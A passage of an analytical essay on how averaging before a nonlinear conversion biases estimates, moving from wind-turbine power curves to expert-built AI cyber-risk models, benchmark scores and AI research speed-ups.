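McCandless and Haupt then analyzed measurements from five 2 MW turbines at the Shagaya wind farm, in flat desert in western Kuwait. The records ran from September 2017 to May 2018. After removing periods with missing data or stopped turbines, they had 23,679 ten-minute records with measured power from all five. According to the abstract, the results were similar to the simulation, with a mean difference of about 68 kW per turbine between converted and measured power.

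Very little of that 68 kW is averaging error. The super-turbine method had a mean absolute error of 68.83 kW per turbine. Converting each turbine's speed separately removed the averaging error and lowered this figure to 68.52 kW, a reduction of less than half of one percent.

The reason is that the five turbines had nearly the same wind, with a standard deviation between them of only 0.26 metres per second. In the simulation, a standard deviation of 1 caused an error of 36 kW at a mean speed of 7 metres per second, which is close to the average speed at Shagaya. Scaling that error by the variance (0.26², or 0.068) gives an expected error of about 2.4 kW. McCandless and Haupt report a mean absolute difference of 2.63 kW per turbine, apparently between the two methods, although their wording is ambiguous. If that reading is right, the real averaging error was close to the predicted error.

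An error of 2.63 kW can have almost no effect on the total because the other errors are much larger and go in both directions. Shifting every estimate by 2 or 3 kW moves some closer to the measured power and others further away.

McCandless and Haupt attribute some of these other errors to the instruments that measured wind speed, which sat behind the turbines' blades, where the air is disturbed. The power curve is another likely source, since it came from the manufacturer and describes ideal conditions. McCandless and Haupt expect a larger averaging error at bigger farms on uneven ground, which is reasonable, but the Kuwait data can't confirm it. In AI evaluation, a large gap between predicted and actual harm would not by itself be evidence of an averaging error. An evaluator would have to calculate the harm at the average score and the average of the harms at the individual scores, then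 compare the two.

McCandless and Haupt also tried to correct the error with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the simulation with the smaller spread, they gave it the super-turbine estimate, the mean speed and the standard deviation between turbines. The forest's error was at most 2.4 kW at every mean speed, while the super-turbine method's error reached 61 kW. When speeds are normally distributed, the mean and standard deviation are therefore enough to remove nearly all the error.

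On the Kuwait data, the same three inputs reduced the error from 68.83 kW to 51.21 kW. Replacing the super-turbine estimate with one that converted each turbine's speed first made almost no difference, at 51.15 kW. Giving the forest every turbine's own wind speed lowered the error slightly, to 50.41 kW. The best version used those individual speeds and the standard deviation of the wind within each ten-minute period, which reduced the error to 44.27 kW, 36% below the original.

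Most of the first improvement probably came from training on measured power, which lets the forest correct for badly placed instruments and an idealised curve. It's impossible to be sure, because McCandless and Haupt didn't report a version without information about spread. They also split the records at random into training and test sets, so many test records were recorded within minutes of a training record, and the forest might do less well in a new season.

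Within ten minutes, gusts commonly give wind speed a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. At a mean of 7 metres per second, that is 0.7 metres per second, and the variance is about seven times the variance between the five turbines. Averaging over ten minutes could therefore matter more at Shagaya than averaging over turbines, but how much error it causes depends on how engineers made the power curve.

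### Curves fitted to averages

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for the wind industry, recommends estimating a power curve from a working turbine's records. *Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process for Building Terrain-Incorporating Wind Power Curves* (2026) describes the procedure. Engineers sort the records into narrow bins by wind speed, average the power in each bin, and draw a smooth curve through the averages. The records are already averages. In the example data in IEC's *Wind Turbines* (2005), each record is the average of measurements taken every second for ten minutes.

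During those ten minutes, the turbine responds to each gust, and the instruments average the resulting power. The recorded power is therefore averaged after the conversion from speed to power, while the recorded speed is an ordinary mean. A curve fitted to such records gives the right mean power for a ten-minute mean speed because the fit already corrects for the error that averaging the speed first would cause.

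This works only while the spread stays the same. Engineers measure the spread by turbulence intensity, the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean. On the cubic part of the curve, mean power is 3% higher than in a steady wind when turbulence intensity is 10%, and 12% higher when it is 20%. A curve measured at a site with 10% turbulence intensity would therefore be about 8% too low for a site with 20%.

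Applying this curve to the wind speed at every second and then averaging the results would also give the wrong answer. The curve already includes the 3% that turbulence adds, so this calculation would count it twice.

The effect reverses near rated power. A hypothetical turbine's output follows the cube of the wind speed up to 12 metres per second and is constant above that. In a steady wind of 12 metres per second, it runs at full power. If the speed varies around 12, the turbine loses power in the lulls but can't gain any in the gusts. With normally distributed speeds, it averages 94% of rated power at a turbulence intensity of 5%, 89% at 10% and 85% at 15%. An engineer who measured the power curve at 10% turbulence would wrongly expect 89% at the other intensities too.

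The fitted curve accounts only for variation within each ten-minute record, not for differences between turbines or between one ten-minute period and the next. McCandless and Haupt are therefore right to recommend converting each turbine's average speed separately, even when the curve is fitted to ten-minute averages.

A harm curve fitted to average scores would behave the same way. Suppose researchers have records of many past AI systems attempting the cyberattack that needs three successful steps. Each system's success rate at a single step was 20 percentage points above its average against half of all targets and 20 points below it against the rest. The researchers plot the share of each system's attacks that did damage against its average success rate at a single step. At an average of 40%, their curve gives an 11.2% chance of damage, which is correct for a similar system.

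This curve already includes the effect of the spread, so an evaluator who applied it separately to success rates of 20% and 60% would count that effect twice and get 16%. The curve also can't distinguish between two new systems that both average 40%, giving 11.2% for each. If one succeeds 40% of the time against every target, its true chance of damage is 6.4%. If the other succeeds 10% of the time against half the targets and 70% against the rest, its true chance is 17.2%.

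The evaluator should therefore convert each score to harm before averaging if the harm curve describes the harm at a single level of capability. If the curve was derived from average scores and overall outcomes, averaging first is right for systems whose scores are spread about as widely as those of the systems used to derive it, and neither method is right for other systems.

### Correcting for a different spread

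The wind industry has a method for adjusting a power curve from one level of turbulence to another. IEC (2017) lists it as "turbulence normalisation". The Power Curve Working Group, an industry group that studies turbine performance, explains the steps in *Turbulence Correction Method*.

Engineers first estimate a zero-turbulence curve, which gives the turbine's output at each instantaneous wind speed. They start by assuming no output below the cut-in speed, rated power above a certain speed, and a fixed share of the wind's energy in between. To simulate the test site, they assume that the speeds within each ten-minute period follow a normal distribution around the period's mean, with the site's turbulence intensity. They multiply the output at each speed by that speed's probability and add up the results. They adjust the zero-turbulence curve and repeat the simulation until the simulated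 and measured curves agree on rated power to within 0.1%, on cut-in speed to within half a metre per second, and closely on the turbine's maximum efficiency.

With the zero-turbulence curve, they can simulate output at any turbulence intensity. The correction is the difference between two simulations:

corrected power = measured curve + simulated power at the new site − simulated power at the test site

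The Working Group trusts the simulation to give this difference but not the power itself, which makes sense because a flaw that affects both sites equally cancels out. A last refinement to the zero-turbulence curve sometimes raises it above the turbine's rated power. This is physically impossible, but the group keeps the refinement because it tends to make the final correction more accurate.

The method relies on some strong assumptions. *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve* (2023) notes that the standard itself suggests the normal distribution, and the Working Group also assumes that output follows every change in wind speed perfectly. A real rotor is heavy, so it takes time to speed up or slow down.

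*Influence of turbulence on wind turbine power curves* (Bardal, 2017) tested the correction on a 3 MW turbine in Norway. Bardal divided the records at a turbulence intensity of 10% and made a power curve from each part. The low-turbulence curve implied 11,774 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the high-turbulence curve implied 11,490, about 2.5% less. Correcting the low-turbulence curve to high turbulence lowered its estimate to 11,652, and correcting the high-turbulence curve to low turbulence raised its estimate to 11,619. Each correction closed a little under half of the gap.

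The turbine would produce less in turbulent wind, so the losses near rated power must have outweighed the gains at low speeds. These opposite effects also help explain why the gap over a year is only 2.5%. The correction may have missed the other half because, as Bardal points out, turbulence also affects the rotor's aerodynamics directly, separately from averaging. The laser instrument that measured the wind was also unreliable for rapid changes in speed. An earlier paper, *Dependence of Power Performance on Atmospheric Conditions and Possible Corrections* (Wagenaar and Eecen, 2011), found that correcting for turbulence reduced the scatter in a 2.5 MW research turbine's power in most cases.

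The broadest evidence comes from Lee, Stuart and colleagues (2020), in *The Power Curve Working Group's assessment of wind turbine power performance prediction*. They collected results from 55 turbine tests by nine organisations in several countries. For each test, a shared program made a power curve from a narrow range of ordinary conditions. By default, these were a turbulence intensity of 8% to 12% and moderate wind shear (the change in wind speed with height). The program then predicted the turbine's output in all other conditions, with and without corrections. Lee and colleagues tried the IEC correction and three methods that used observed patterns of error.

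At low wind speeds, the errors were in the direction that Jensen's inequality predicts. In a summary of 16 data sets, uncorrected power curves typically predicted too much power when turbulence was low and too little when it was high. The IEC correction significantly reduced the average error in light, turbulent winds, where the convex part of the curve matters most.

It did less well in stronger winds, which produce most of the electricity. In strong winds with low turbulence, the three methods that used observed errors were significantly better than no correction, but the IEC method was not. All four had trouble in roughly the top fifth of the range between the cut-in speed and the speed at which a turbine reaches rated power, where the curve bends downward.

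Across all conditions outside the ordinary range, each of the four correction methods reduced the average error. None of those improvements remained statistically significant after Lee and colleagues removed the tests with the largest gains and allowed for the number of comparisons. In more than half of the tests, the data set mattered more than the choice of method, and Lee and colleagues lacked the background information to explain why. All four methods improved the predictions in 14 tests and made them worse in seven.

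Even with a well-understood curve and direct measurements of the spread, the formula predicts the direction of the averaging error better than its size. Turbulence tends to come with other changes in the wind, and the correction can't separate their effects from those of turbulence. An AI system with unusually uneven scores might also differ from earlier systems in other ways that affect harm, and a correction for spread alone would miss those.

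Lee and colleagues found that corrections of this kind had not become normal practice in the industry. The IEC's current procedure, *Wind energy generation systems* (2022), still measures the performance of a single turbine. *Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* notes that nearly all published power curves use data from a turbine at one location, and it includes the surrounding terrain to try to make curves that transfer better.

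*Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026) adapts curves from one wind farm for use at another, with mean wind speed and turbulence intensity as inputs. A model with both inputs can estimate from the data how the spread of wind speeds changes mean power, without a zero-turbulence curve or an assumption about the distribution of gusts. The equivalent for AI would be a harm curve that takes both the mean and the standard deviation of a system's scores. Fitting one would require records of actual harm from systems whose scores had different spreads.

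## What expert-built risk models say about the shape of the harm curve

Nobody has records linking AI systems' scores to the harm the systems later caused, so researchers can't fit a harm curve to data. They have instead asked experts to estimate how much harm would follow from a given level of capability. The most detailed estimates concern cyberattacks and come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. These estimates give some reasons to expect a convex curve but don't establish one.

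### Why harm could rise faster than capability

SaferAI's models treat the yearly harm from one type of attack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without AI. Small criminal groups break into firms of 75 to 250 employees through flaws in public-facing software, copy the firms' data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. The central estimates are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

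If AI raises all four factors, their product can bend upward even when none of the factors does. Let c be capability relative to some starting level, and suppose the factors grow as c^p, c^q, c^r and c^s. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so:

harm = $102 million × c^(p + q + r + s)

For positive exponents, this curve is convex when their sum is more than 1. Suppose each of the four factors grows only with the square root of capability, a concave curve. The four exponents of ½ add up to 2, so harm grows with the square of capability. If capability doubles, 14 groups each make 283 attempts, and each attempt has a 9% chance of success and does $1.1 million of damage if it succeeds. Yearly harm then quadruples to about $410 million.

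If capability is half the starting level in half of all cases and one and a half times that level in the other half, the mean is unchanged, so averaging capability before converting it to harm still gives $102 million. Converting each level to harm before averaging gives $128 million, 25% more. If each factor were proportional to capability, harm would grow with the fourth power of capability, and the same spread would raise the correct figure to $262 million. If each factor grew only with the fifth root of capability, the exponents would add up to 0.8, making the curve concave, and averaging first would overstate harm by about 2%.

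Multiplication therefore makes convexity plausible without guaranteeing it. The answer depends on how fast the factors rise and whether they rise together.

### The SaferAI cyber models

Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, from an amateur altering invoices to a state agency stealing weapons designs. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. In the ransomware example, nine steps can fail, and each has between about a 50% and 90% chance of success. Multiplying these chances gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance of success.

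Adding AI to the models requires a value for each factor at each level of capability. The levels come from two benchmarks: Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, the nine estimated the factors for an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates.

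This took weeks of work for one scenario, so the other eight use simulated experts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered similar questions as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. In each of many runs, it picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Because it multiplies before averaging, the result includes the covariance that arises when an expert who expects many more attackers also expects a higher success rate.

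The models cover three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical "saturated" system that reliably solves the benchmarks' tasks. The October 2025 systems raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They lowered it for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The saturated system raised the estimates again.

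Which of the four factors contributed most to the increases varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Some factors fell while others rose, so the results fit the multiplicative argument only loosely.

The simulated experts may partly explain why the two scenarios showed no uplift. In their explanations, they suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean, so expected harm can fall even if the most likely value doesn't.

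For small-firm ransomware, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. With the October 2025 systems, the simulated experts' most likely figure for yearly harm was about $103 million, with a 5% chance that harm would exceed $1.7 billion. With a saturated system, those figures rose to about $196 million and $2.9 billion.

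The human experts' distributions also had heavier tails at higher levels of capability. With AI, their mean estimate of total harm was higher than the middle half of the simulated values, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected harm. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Heavier tails mean experts are less sure how high the curve goes, which isn't evidence that it bends upward. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

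### Reducing an uneven system to one level

These models measure capability by the hardest task a system can solve, not by its mean score. The experts assumed that a system that could solve one task could also solve every easier one, but real systems sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had came from an OpenAI coding agent. It found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st among 47 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the model treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

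Cybench needed a similar conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks, so the risk model assumes that Claude could solve the easiest 48% and none of the others.

In both cases, the averaging happens before the experts' estimates are applied. Placing the coding agent at rank 14 understates the risk if harm depends mainly on the hardest things a system can do. It overstates the risk if harm depends on doing easy things reliably, because the model counts 12 tasks that the agent failed as solved.

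The software could handle an uneven system better. Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using these networks to aid decisions under uncertainty. SaferAI's networks accept a probability for each capability level, although Murray and colleagues put 100% on a single level. An evaluator who knew how a system's capability varied between targets could enter that distribution and convert each level to risk before averaging.

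### Can the estimates show curvature?

With three capability levels, the only test of curvature is whether the middle estimate falls below a straight line between the other two. The result depends on where the middle level is on the capability scale, and the two benchmarks place it differently. On Cybench, the October 2025 level is the 19th task by difficulty and the saturated level is the 38th, so the middle level is halfway up the scale. On BountyBench, the levels are the 14th and 47th tasks, so it is only 30% of the way up. If the October 2025 systems accounted for 40% of the total rise in harm, the curve would be convex by Cybench's ranking and concave by BountyBench's.

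A concave curve can't fall and then rise on any scale, so the scenarios in which harm did so seem to avoid this problem. The initial fall is weak evidence, though, because it may come from the simulated experts' narrow ranges.

The human experts' comments suggest that the shape of the curve differs from step to step. Their estimates for gaining initial access were flat for the easier tasks, jumped, and then flattened again. Their estimates for executing malicious code rose fairly smoothly, while those for the final encryption of a victim's systems stayed flat and then rose sharply. A product of such curves could be convex over one range and concave over another.

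An earlier elicitation study used more capability levels for a single step of an attack. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour online workshop in which experts considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company. The experts were told that the group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They were then asked, for each of five Cybench puzzles, how that chance would change if the group had an AI system that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The study measured a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it.

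The study's overall estimate was 30–35% with the AI of early 2025 and 40–65% with a system that solved the hardest Cybench tasks. The experts worked in two groups. Group A thought a system able to solve the hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B thought isolated puzzles gave little evidence about the messier work of making real malware. The table shows mean final estimates from the five experts who answered for every puzzle.

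| Fastest human time on hardest task solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Across all five experts, the estimates rise, pause and rise again, so the curve is neither convex nor concave. Group A's estimate dips at 123 minutes because one member considered that puzzle more tedious than creative, and so less relevant to malware than the quicker puzzle before it. The upward trend may be partly due to the method, since the puzzles came in order of increasing difficulty and some participants said afterwards that this had inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

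### The problem of units

The shape of the curve through Group B's first four estimates depends on how time is plotted. The estimates rise by 2 percentage points over the first 35 extra minutes, by 2.5 over the next 81 and by 3 over the next 121. Each additional minute adds less, so the curve is concave. But a researcher could just as reasonably plot the estimates against the logarithm of time, where each doubling takes up the same distance. The gains per doubling are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.0 points, so the same four estimates then form a convex curve.

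The sign of the averaging error also depends on whether we average the minutes or their logarithms. Suppose criminals have a system at the 7-minute level half the time and one at the 244-minute level the other half. Group B's estimates then give an average chance of success of 29.3%. The mean of 7 and 244 is about 126 minutes, and Group B's estimates at that level give a 30.1% chance, which is too high. Averaging the logarithms instead gives about 41 minutes and a 27.5% chance, which is too low.

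Rescaling capability scores with an increasing function keeps systems in the same order but can bend the harm curve either way. In the extreme case, an evaluator could use harm itself as the measure of capability, which would turn any rising harm curve into a straight line. Rescaling doesn't affect the result of converting each score to harm and then averaging, because each case keeps its own level of harm, but it can change the result of averaging the scores first and then converting.

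The percentage of tasks solved has no natural unit either. If a 40-task benchmark gains 20 tasks that are all about equally difficult, a third of the new scale depends on that one level of difficulty. A system that reaches that level will gain many points at once, and the harm curve will look flatter there, although the risk hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues had a version of this problem in their nine-scenario study, where the experts' estimates rose faster along the BountyBench tasks than along the Cybench tasks. They couldn't tell whether BountyBench was more relevant to real attacks or just covered a wider range of difficulty.

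The averaging error is still meaningful, because an evaluator who averages percentages of tasks solved needs a harm curve in those same units, and that curve has a definite shape. But knowing that harm is convex in "capability", with no scale specified, isn't enough to determine whether a particular average understates risk.

### Where harm could level off

Even if harm accelerates at first, some of the factors that determine it have upper limits. The ransomware groups' 6.4% chance of success can rise about 16-fold at most, at which point every attempt succeeds. After that, greater skill adds harm only if it brings more attackers, more attempts or more damage from each attack.

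Those factors also have limits. A firm with $10 million to $50 million in revenue can pay only so much, and a higher demand may put it out of business. Some experts in the ransomware study argued that the main barrier for new attackers was social, because established ransomware operators want partners with a reputation or a deposit. Others pointed out that more attempts would attract more police attention. Isolated networks and offline backups can also stop even a highly skilled attacker. If these limits take effect, the upper part of the curve is concave, and averaging first overstates the harm there.

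SaferAI's models leave out how attackers and defenders react. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI explains that the models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant while AI improves. A reader objected in a comment below the article that attacks could rise sharply once they become profitable, while large losses would push firms to spend more on defence. The first effect would make the harm curve steeper and the second would flatten it. SaferAI accepted both points in its reply and called the static nature of its models probably their biggest drawback.

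The type of harm a model counts can also create a ceiling. Suppose each hacker capable of building a destructive computer worm has an independent 1% chance of releasing one in a given year. Doubling the number of such hackers from 100 to 200 doubles the expected number of releases from one to two, but raises the chance of at least one release only from 63% to 87%. The same rise in capability therefore gives a straight line if the threshold concerns the number of attacks and a concave curve if it concerns whether any attack happens.

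### Evidence from 2026

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, model this kind of threat. They argue that one skill, building "elite exploits", holds most attackers back. These exploits take control of widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers publicly leaked such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively.

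Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, 17 to 21 per round. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one where AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high, and expected yearly damage from worms was two to five times as high.

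This bottleneck suggests a harm curve that stays fairly flat until AI supplies the missing skill, then climbs steeply. A system that usually fails to build such exploits but succeeds against a few common programs could then be much more dangerous than its average score suggests. But the survey compares only two levels of capability, so it measures how much harm increases between them without showing the shape of the curve. The uplift scenario does use a more natural unit than a benchmark score, the share of hackers who could do something harmful.

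In the survey, experts' median date for this level of uplift was 2031 and forecasters' was 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is far better at building exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates are probably too late.

Estimates for biological risks have a similar form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts predicted that this risk would increase substantially if language models passed certain tests. Such conditional forecasts can support a threshold at the tested level, but they show little about how risk changes between levels.

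Real incidents might eventually settle the question, but SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against them. Insurers' records provide some early evidence. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), by the insurer Resilience, reports that AI has made older methods such as phishing much more effective. Resilience received no claims from the most prominent AI attacks of early 2026, including a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human operator.

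Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows that in Europe and the UK, claims from medium-sized and large businesses were at their least frequent in five years, while smaller firms' claims became more frequent and more costly. This resembles SaferAI's ransomware results, in which AI helped attackers much more against small firms than against large ones. The multiplicative argument also requires frequency and cost to rise together, as they did for smaller firms. If each rises by 40%, total losses nearly double.

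Insurance claims can't separate AI's contribution to losses from the effects of changes in defences, criminals' choice of targets or who buys insurance. They also record when losses occurred, but not how capable the attackers' AI systems were. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests a simpler check, in which a model needs review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses barely move. That would test the height of the harm curve, but testing its curvature would require loss data from at least three levels of capability, with capability measured on the scale evaluators use for their averages.

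## What scores on sets of tasks show

The energy in the wind adds up hour by hour, so it is always right to cube each hour's speed before averaging. Harm doesn't always add up task by task, because an attacker may need an AI system to succeed at several tasks in a row, or at only one of several. How the tasks combine determines whether averaging their scores understates or overstates the danger.

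### Required, alternative and separate tasks

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at one task and 10% of the time at another, and the two results are independent. Its mean score is 50%.

If harm requires success at both tasks, its true chance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Using only the mean gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, nearly three times the true chance. If success at either task is enough, the attacker fails only when both tasks fail, so the chance of harm is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Using the mean gives 75%, which is too low.

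The tasks could also be separate routes to harm. Suppose each route needs its own task to succeed twice in a row. The stronger task then leads to harm 81% of the time and the weaker one 1% of the time, an average of 41% per route. This case resembles the wind, and converting each score before averaging gives the right answer. In the other two cases, it gives a worse answer than the plain mean does:

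| How the tasks combine | True chance of harm | From the mean score | Converting each score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| Either is enough | 91% | 75% | 59% |
| Separate routes, two successes each | 41% | 25% | 41% |

Converting first gives the wrong answer in the top two rows because it squares each task's success rate (or failure rate) separately. That would be correct for two targets, one with a 90% success rate at both steps and one with 10% at both, but these rows describe a single attack with one easy step and one hard step.

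Each estimate in the mean-score column is off by 0.16, which is the variance of the scores, since each score is 0.4 away from the mean. The true chance is 0.25 − 0.16 when both tasks are required, 0.75 + 0.16 when either is enough, and 0.25 + 0.16 when the routes are separate. An evaluator who knows the mean and the variance but not how the tasks combine can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

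With more than two required tasks, the mean still overstates the chance of completing them all. This follows from applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The score to use for required tasks is therefore the geometric mean, which in the two-task example is the square root of 0.09, or 30%. For alternative tasks, the same calculation on the failure rates gives an equivalent score of 70%. A capability threshold of 60% should therefore stop this system if either task is enough to cause harm, but not if harm requires both.

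Whether or not the two successes are independent, the chance that both tasks succeed can't be more than 10%, and the chance that at least one succeeds can't be less than 90%, so the 25% and 75% calculated from the mean are both impossible.

### Steps and targets together

Averaging first understated the risk of the cyberattack in the earlier examples, even though the attack required three successes. This happened because success rates varied between targets, while every step against a given target was equally hard. Variation between the steps of one attack makes averaging first overstate the risk, and real attacks have both kinds of variation.

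Suppose an attack has two steps. A system's success rates on them are 90% and 50% against one kind of target, and 50% and 10% against another. Attacks on the first kind succeed 45% of the time and attacks on the second 5%, an average of 25%. Using the mean of all four scores, 50%, for both steps also gives 25%. The variation between targets raises the true figure by 4 percentage points, and the variation between steps lowers it by 4. So the average isn't necessarily misleading when scores vary widely.

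The safe procedure is to multiply the success rates along each attack, as SaferAI's attack models do, and then average over targets. A benchmark that reports only one score per skill, averaged over all targets, doesn't give enough information to do this. In the example, it would report 70% for the first step and 30% for the second, and multiplying those gives 21%, which is 4 points too low. The difference is the covariance between the two steps' success rates, which is positive because the targets that are easy at one step are also easy at the other.

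### How uneven real systems are

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's AI agents finish its own research tasks without human help. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Because these two rates cover a different period, they aren't components of the October averages.

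The mean of 79% and 25% is 52%. Training a model and putting it into service would require both kinds of work. With one task of each kind and independent results, agents would complete both without help 20% of the time, compared with 27% if calculated from the mean. If completing either task were enough, they would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 77% if calculated from the mean. These errors are less than half as large as in the invented example, but they are big enough to matter near a threshold.

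When a project requires several tasks, one weak skill can prevent a system from finishing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR assessed public models on skills relevant to AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Suppose a project has ten required steps, and a system succeeds 90% of the time at nine of them and never at the tenth. Its mean score is 81%. Applying that rate to every step would give a 12% chance of finishing the project alone, but the true chance is zero. If the system then learns to do the last step 90% of the time, its mean score rises by only 9 points, but its chance of finishing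 rises from zero to 35%.

### Nearly right on everything, fully right on little

Success at one part of a job often goes with success at the others, and Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark shows how much this can matter. It gives a system a set of documents and a brief request like one a law firm partner might send an associate. A language model then grades the work against criteria written by experts. Each task has between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56, and the standard score counts a task as a success only if the work meets all of them.

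Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, reports that over 1,235 tasks the model met 92.0% of the criteria on average but completed only 16.9% of the tasks in full.

The figure is low, but much higher than multiplying the success rates for each criterion would predict. If Mythos 5 had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would fully complete a task with 56 criteria only 0.9% of the time, and one of the shortest tasks, with 23 criteria, 15% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster in some tasks, leaving others almost perfect.

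Clustering raises the figure through the same averaging error as in the wind. The chance of meeting 56 independent criteria is the 56th power of the chance of meeting one, which is an extremely convex curve. Suppose a system has a 99.7% chance of meeting each criterion on a fifth of the tasks and a 90.1% chance on the rest. Its average is still 92%, but it would complete 17% of the tasks in full, close to the real result. Nearly all of those would come from the easy fifth. (Mistakes within one task may also have a common cause, such as overlooking a document, which would raise the figure in a similar way.)

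A system that meets 92% of the criteria on average could fully complete anywhere from 0% to 92% of the tasks. If every task had 56 criteria and the system missed four or five each time, it would complete no tasks. If it met every criterion on 92% of tasks and none on the others, it would complete 92% of them.

Which of the two scores matters for risk depends on who is using the system. If Anthropic averaged the criteria task by task, Mythos 5 still met about 90% of the criteria on the tasks it didn't fully complete, which leaves about five mistakes in a typical task. An experienced lawyer could probably find and fix these. On a dangerous project, an expert might be able to do the same, while a beginner might not know that anything was wrong. One score is far above a 50% threshold and the other is far below it, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify which score it applies to.

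### Averaging speed-ups

Developers also worry about how much AI speeds up AI research, and averaging the speed-ups on different tasks can easily exaggerate this. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes half of that work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The project then takes 5 hours for the first half and 50 for the second, so it goes 1.8 times faster overall, while the mean of the two speed-ups, 10 and 1, is 5.5.

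A project's total time is the sum of the times its tasks take. Each task's time is proportional to 1 divided by its speed-up, which is a convex curve, so calculating the total from the average speed-up understates it. Even if AI did half the work instantly but didn't speed up the rest, the project would go only twice as fast.

A speed-up of 5.5 would be right only if extra output of the kind of work that AI speeds up could make up for missing output of the other kind. Researchers who spent 50 hours on each kind with AI's help would produce what used to take 500 hours of one and 50 hours of the other, or 550 hours' worth of work in 100 hours. But if one kind could replace the other, they would do better to spend all their time on the faster kind, for a speed-up of 10.

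OpenAI's success rates can be converted to hours. If an agent's successes take no human time and its failures leave a person with the whole task, agents that succeed 79% of the time at one kind of work and 25% at another would leave people with 21% and 75% of the hours. If the two kinds of work originally took equal time, 48% of the total hours remain, which is a speed-up of 2.1. The mean success rate of 52% gives the same answer, because the hours saved are proportional to the success rate. Converting each success rate to a speed-up gives 4.8 and 1.3, and their mean of about 3 is too high. Converting scores before averaging them helps only if the converted quantities can be added across tasks, as hours can.

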